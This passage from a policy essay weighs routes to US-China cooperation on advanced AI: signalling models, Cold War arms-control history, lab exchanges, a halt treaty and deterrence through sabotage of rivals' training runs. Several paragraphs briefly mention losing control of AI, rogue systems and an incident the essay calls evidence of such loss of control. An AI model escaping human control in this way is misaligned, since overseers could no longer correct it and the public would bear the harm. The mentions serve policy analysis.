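A government learns about its rival's intentions only from actions that a hostile state would be less likely to take. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that Beijing wants mutual security rather than domination. If Beijing would accept an incident channel in either case, its acceptance leaves the estimate at 30%. Now suppose it would accept some more costly step with a probability of 90% if it wanted security, and only 20% if it wanted domination. Acceptance would then raise the estimate to

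$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 66\%$$

The central difficulty with zero-regret steps is that taking one doesn't show whether a state is hostile. The steps are attractive because a state loses nothing by taking them, but a hostile state can take them for the same reason. A long series of them is therefore no better evidence of a state's intentions than a single step.

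Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that a cooperative step is convincing only if trustworthy states are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In the version of his model that Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, two states meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or defect. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other by defecting while the other cooperates. An untrustworthy state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either type loses 1 if it is exploited and gets nothing if both defect. Payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake in the first step relative to the second.

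Let t be each side's initial estimate that the other is trustworthy. Working through the payoffs, a cooperative first step separates the two kinds of state when

$$2t \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

The value of the first step relative to the second, α, has to fall within a range that depends on the level of trust, t. When t is one third, the first step has to be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. When t is a half or more, there is no upper limit. Below the range, a hostile state also cooperates at first, because deceiving its rival lets it win more at the second step. Above it, even a trustworthy state is too afraid to cooperate. A zero-regret step puts nothing at risk, so its α is effectively zero, which is too low at any level of trust above zero.

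Kydd draws an optimistic conclusion from the model, because some suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. If trust (t) is 10%, the size of the first step (α) has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, hostile players made more than 40% of the cooperative first moves. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, hostile players made about 15% of them. Lasting cooperation between trustworthy players was most common when the first round's relative value was between these two levels, as Kydd's theory predicts.

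It was also much rarer than the theory predicts. When trust was lowest, with a one in three chance that the other player was trustworthy, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor model of governments, but they knew the exact odds and payoffs. Officials in Washington and Beijing know neither, and they probably start with less trust.

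A zero-regret step could still reveal a state's intentions if it placed no burden on an honest state and a heavy one on a hostile state. A reliable monitor on a data centre comes close, since it is a serious problem only for an operator planning a forbidden run. But by the time two states install such monitors, they have already agreed to most of a treaty. The smaller steps they can take now have to lead to larger coordination in some way other than by proving good faith.

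### Experts who carry an idea home

A government can change its policy without trusting its rival any more than before, if its own experts persuade it that the policy was a mistake. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share a view of a problem. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argues that such networks help states identify their interests. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the shared practice of nuclear arms control to a community of American experts.

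The best-known case concerns missile defence. In talks with Soviet colleagues in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would not stop a determined attacker and would provoke an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities. According to the physicist von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

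The scientists were only part of the reason the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. President Johnson had written to Kosygin in 1967 to suggest that both sides hold back, and he deferred American deployment while he waited. The Soviet government agreed to negotiate in 1968, and American satellites showed that work had stopped at one unfinished site near Moscow. Bunn and Holloway therefore treat the case as a partly successful exchange of restraint. It is hard to say how much the scientists added, but Johnson's offer presumably had a better chance because the Soviet government's own advisers had begun to agree with it.

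The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It did not end the arms race, and both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles.

After President Reagan announced his "Star Wars" plan for missile defence in 1983, Soviet scientists tried to persuade Americans with arguments against missile defence that they had first heard from Americans. Von Hippel (2013) recalls a letter asking whether American scientists had changed their minds. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov and his colleagues then published calculations showing that cheap countermeasures could defeat defences in space. The calculations had almost no direct effect on the American debate, according to von Hippel's earlier article, but they helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a matching system.

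Von Hippel took part in these later exchanges, so he is not a neutral witness. According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers think such networks had negligible influence, though Evangelista disagrees. Experts can also agree without their governments doing so. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists agreed on a network of stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. When diplomats met that autumn, the American delegation brought new evidence that the network might have to be larger, and the Soviet side suspected a trick.

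Zero-regret steps can follow this route, because a sound technical argument is still sound when it comes from an enemy. The track two meetings and shared tests already under discussion would let Chinese and American scientists check each other's reasoning. Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States could greatly influence China by showing honestly what it has observed. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of losing control of advanced AI. But the scientists also need a leader who listens to them. Velikhov knew Gorbachev personally, and it is not clear that any AI scientist has similar access to Xi or Trump today.

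### Laboratories and spacecraft

Offices and routines can keep cooperation going after the leaders who began it are gone. The seismic experts in Geneva met through the worst years of the 1980s, whereas the restraint that Kennedy and Khrushchev began in 1963 ended within about two years. Three other programmes had more mixed results.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons laboratories could barely pay their staff, and bomb material was often poorly guarded. The directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts in February 1992. Scientists began with joint experiments in basic physics and moved on within a few years to fences, sensors and record-keeping for plutonium and enriched uranium. The work eventually covered dozens of Russian sites. It continued through several changes of president in both countries,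 but Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with Washington.

This is probably the clearest example of a small technical step growing into a large programme. But Russia was poor and no longer treated the United States as its main enemy, and American taxpayers covered much of the cost. None of these conditions holds between the United States and China.

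American and Chinese weapons laboratories began their own exchanges in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material in Beijing. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. The exchanges stopped, even though the most serious theft alleged in the Cox Report, of the W88 warhead design, would have taken place before they began, and scholars at Stanford found several of the report's claims poorly supported. The two countries later cooperated again on nuclear security, mostly through civilian agencies, and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

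AI exchanges could end the same way. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and a new accusation could make any American scientist who works with Chinese colleagues look careless or complicit. A government can lower this risk by recording in advance what each exchange will cover, so that it can later show what its scientists did not discuss.

Technical work from American-Soviet space cooperation outlasted the political setbacks that interrupted it. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. The two governments hoped to follow this with joint work between the space shuttle and a Soviet station, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Washington let the space agreement lapse in 1982 after the Polish government imposed martial law. The mission had not prevented relations from souring, but its engineers had built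 a docking system that either side's craft could use. A later version of it joined an American shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995.

The docking system is a good model for what small cooperative steps on AI can leave behind. A tested power meter or an agreed format for incident reports would still be usable after ten years of poor relations, if someone had kept the designs and updated them as the technology changed.

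### Talks that buy time or look responsible

If steps that require no sacrifice reveal nothing about intentions, governments can also use them to hide their intentions. Critics of dialogue with China fear that Beijing will attend meetings for as long as doing so delays new chip controls. Chinese laboratories would gain computing power during each month of delay, with Beijing giving up only its officials' time.

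China's state broadcaster gave this worry some support in a post before the September talks, which asked the United States to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats this as a useful starting point, because the two sides could define the dangers that would justify slowing down. A suspicious American would expect Beijing to argue next that chip controls fall under competition and should therefore be lifted.

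Chinese officials could suspect that Washington is holding the talks to appear responsible. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first session, Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Having ruled out slowing down, the US government could still point to the talks whenever Congress or worried engineers ask what it is doing. Earlier talks offer little reassurance. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) says that recent engagement between the two countries produced little except frustration, although it also says the talks could prepare for more serious coordination.

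The former US officials who value the talks as a view into China's programme reply that Washington would learn something even if Beijing were insincere. Chow reports that one of them, Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export control matters at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a strong argument to make to American hawks, but it is awkward for everyone else because Chinese officials can read it too. If both sides come mainly to collect intelligence, each will tell its delegates to say very little.

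The Center for American Progress replies more convincingly that both governments have selfish reasons to want AI kept under control. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Beijing probably worries more about an American laboratory under pressure from investors than about its own companies. On this view, even a government that doesn't care about its rival's safety would want to know how the rival tests its models.

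The think tank also recommended that both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI, and thought this might be worthwhile for the United States even if China published nothing. Chinese developers would be less likely to lose control of their models, and users elsewhere who download those models would also benefit. The risk, as with any safety technology, is that the recipient responds by developing AI faster.

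The September talks suggest how much cooperation self-interest can produce. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting, a declaration on publishing control research, and a statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI. By the end of the month, the governments had agreed on an incident channel and another exchange by November. They had not announced a definition, a promise to publish research or a plan to discuss pace. They chose the steps that committed them to the least, as both the optimists and the critics would have predicted.

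### The case for a halt

Some people who fear superintelligence think these steps are far too small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, published the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. Besides limiting training, a coalition led by the United States and China would track down existing chips and ban any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Members would sanction countries that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The halt could last for decades.

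The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways of building general AI, because such methods would soon make a limit on computing ineffective. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks without giving inspectors any reason to visit.

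Supporters of a halt can object that small steps use up the political will for large ones. An official who has set up a hotline and exchanged testing methods can tell the public that the problem is under control. The historian Benjamin Wilson makes a similar charge against Cold War arms control in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He argues that an elite group of science advisers presented themselves as progressive but ended up protecting existing military structures. On this reading, the 1972 treaty made the arms race tolerable enough to continue.

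But small steps can displace a halt only if a halt is politically possible, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They also want to reach it in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and share information, so their first stage would look much like the small steps that worry people who want a halt. However, they specify where the stages should end, which makes it harder for a government to stop at the first and call it success.

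The treaty would be far from zero-regret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower, or doubts that the treaty would hold, has much less reason to accept them.

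### Deterrence by sabotage

Other critics think fear will restrain the rivals sooner than cooperation will. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A state could begin by spying on its rival's AI laboratories, then secretly corrupt their training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack their computers or power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb their data centres. Large data centres are easy to find and very hard to bury. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states can reach a standoff based on the threat of such attacks without lengthy negotiations, as long as they all understand it. They regard a treaty to pause AI development without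 verification as ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, object that a state loses little by ignoring the threat of sabotage, because stopping its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged. Suppose victory is worth 100 and losing the project, by either route, is worth 0. If sabotage fails one time in five, continuing is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth 0. To make stopping the better choice, the rival would have to follow successful sabotage with a punishment that takes away more than 25.

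Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a race. A state that wants to protect its project has to spend money on defences instead of research, and a rival can reserve its worst threats for the most dangerous methods. They would draw the line at AI systems that carry out AI research without people. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because states will accept inspections more readily when the alternative is an attack.

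Deterrence depends on some small cooperative steps, so it is not a full alternative to them. The threat of attack works only if each side knows what would provoke one and can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Rivals would need a reliable channel to communicate what would provoke an attack and some form of verification to identify dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear communication and inspections.

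Deterrence would also make some of those steps riskier. A list of data centres and their power supplies would help a saboteur as much as an inspector. Beijing would be warier of joint work on monitoring if Washington had announced that it might attack whatever the monitors found. Secret sabotage could also undermine the incident channel. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues think an attack on one would be easy to disguise. But a state that knows this may suspect an attack whenever a run fails, and would have little reason to believe a rival's denial.

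### Whether a late pivot would be quick enough

All of these routes take time, and Drexler's late pivot leaves little of it. The 1972 treaty on missile defence came eight years after the scientists' first talks on the subject and five years after Johnson's letter. The treaty limiting underground tests took sixteen years to come into force.

AI could advance much faster than that. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI systems ran AI research and made it only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the treaty proposal, has argued that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Even on that timeline, negotiators who began when the danger became plain would probably finish too late if they worked at the pace of 1972.

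Governments can sometimes move quickly. Kennedy announced his halt to atmospheric tests on 10 June 1963, and ministers signed the test ban on 5 August. In 2026 Washington and Beijing held a summit in May and agreed on an incident channel in September. Advanced AI might speed up the engineering, as Drexler expects, but it would do less to speed up the US Senate or persuade a frightened leader that a rival's AI-designed inspection system is safe.

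Scher and colleagues also argue that a late agreement would have to achieve more than an early one, in less time. An agreement needs to control only training until someone has trained a dangerous model, but after that it has to control every computer that could run a copy, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. By then, more countries will also have advanced chips, and some may have built secret data centres.

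Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in eight weeks, but they had already argued about it for five years and knew each other's positions well. They also left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to verify. If rival powers turned to cooperation on AI late, in a crisis, their leaders would probably also sign what their engineers could already check and postpone the rest. Today, they could agree to declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips, but neither side could yet prove to the other what those chips were doing.
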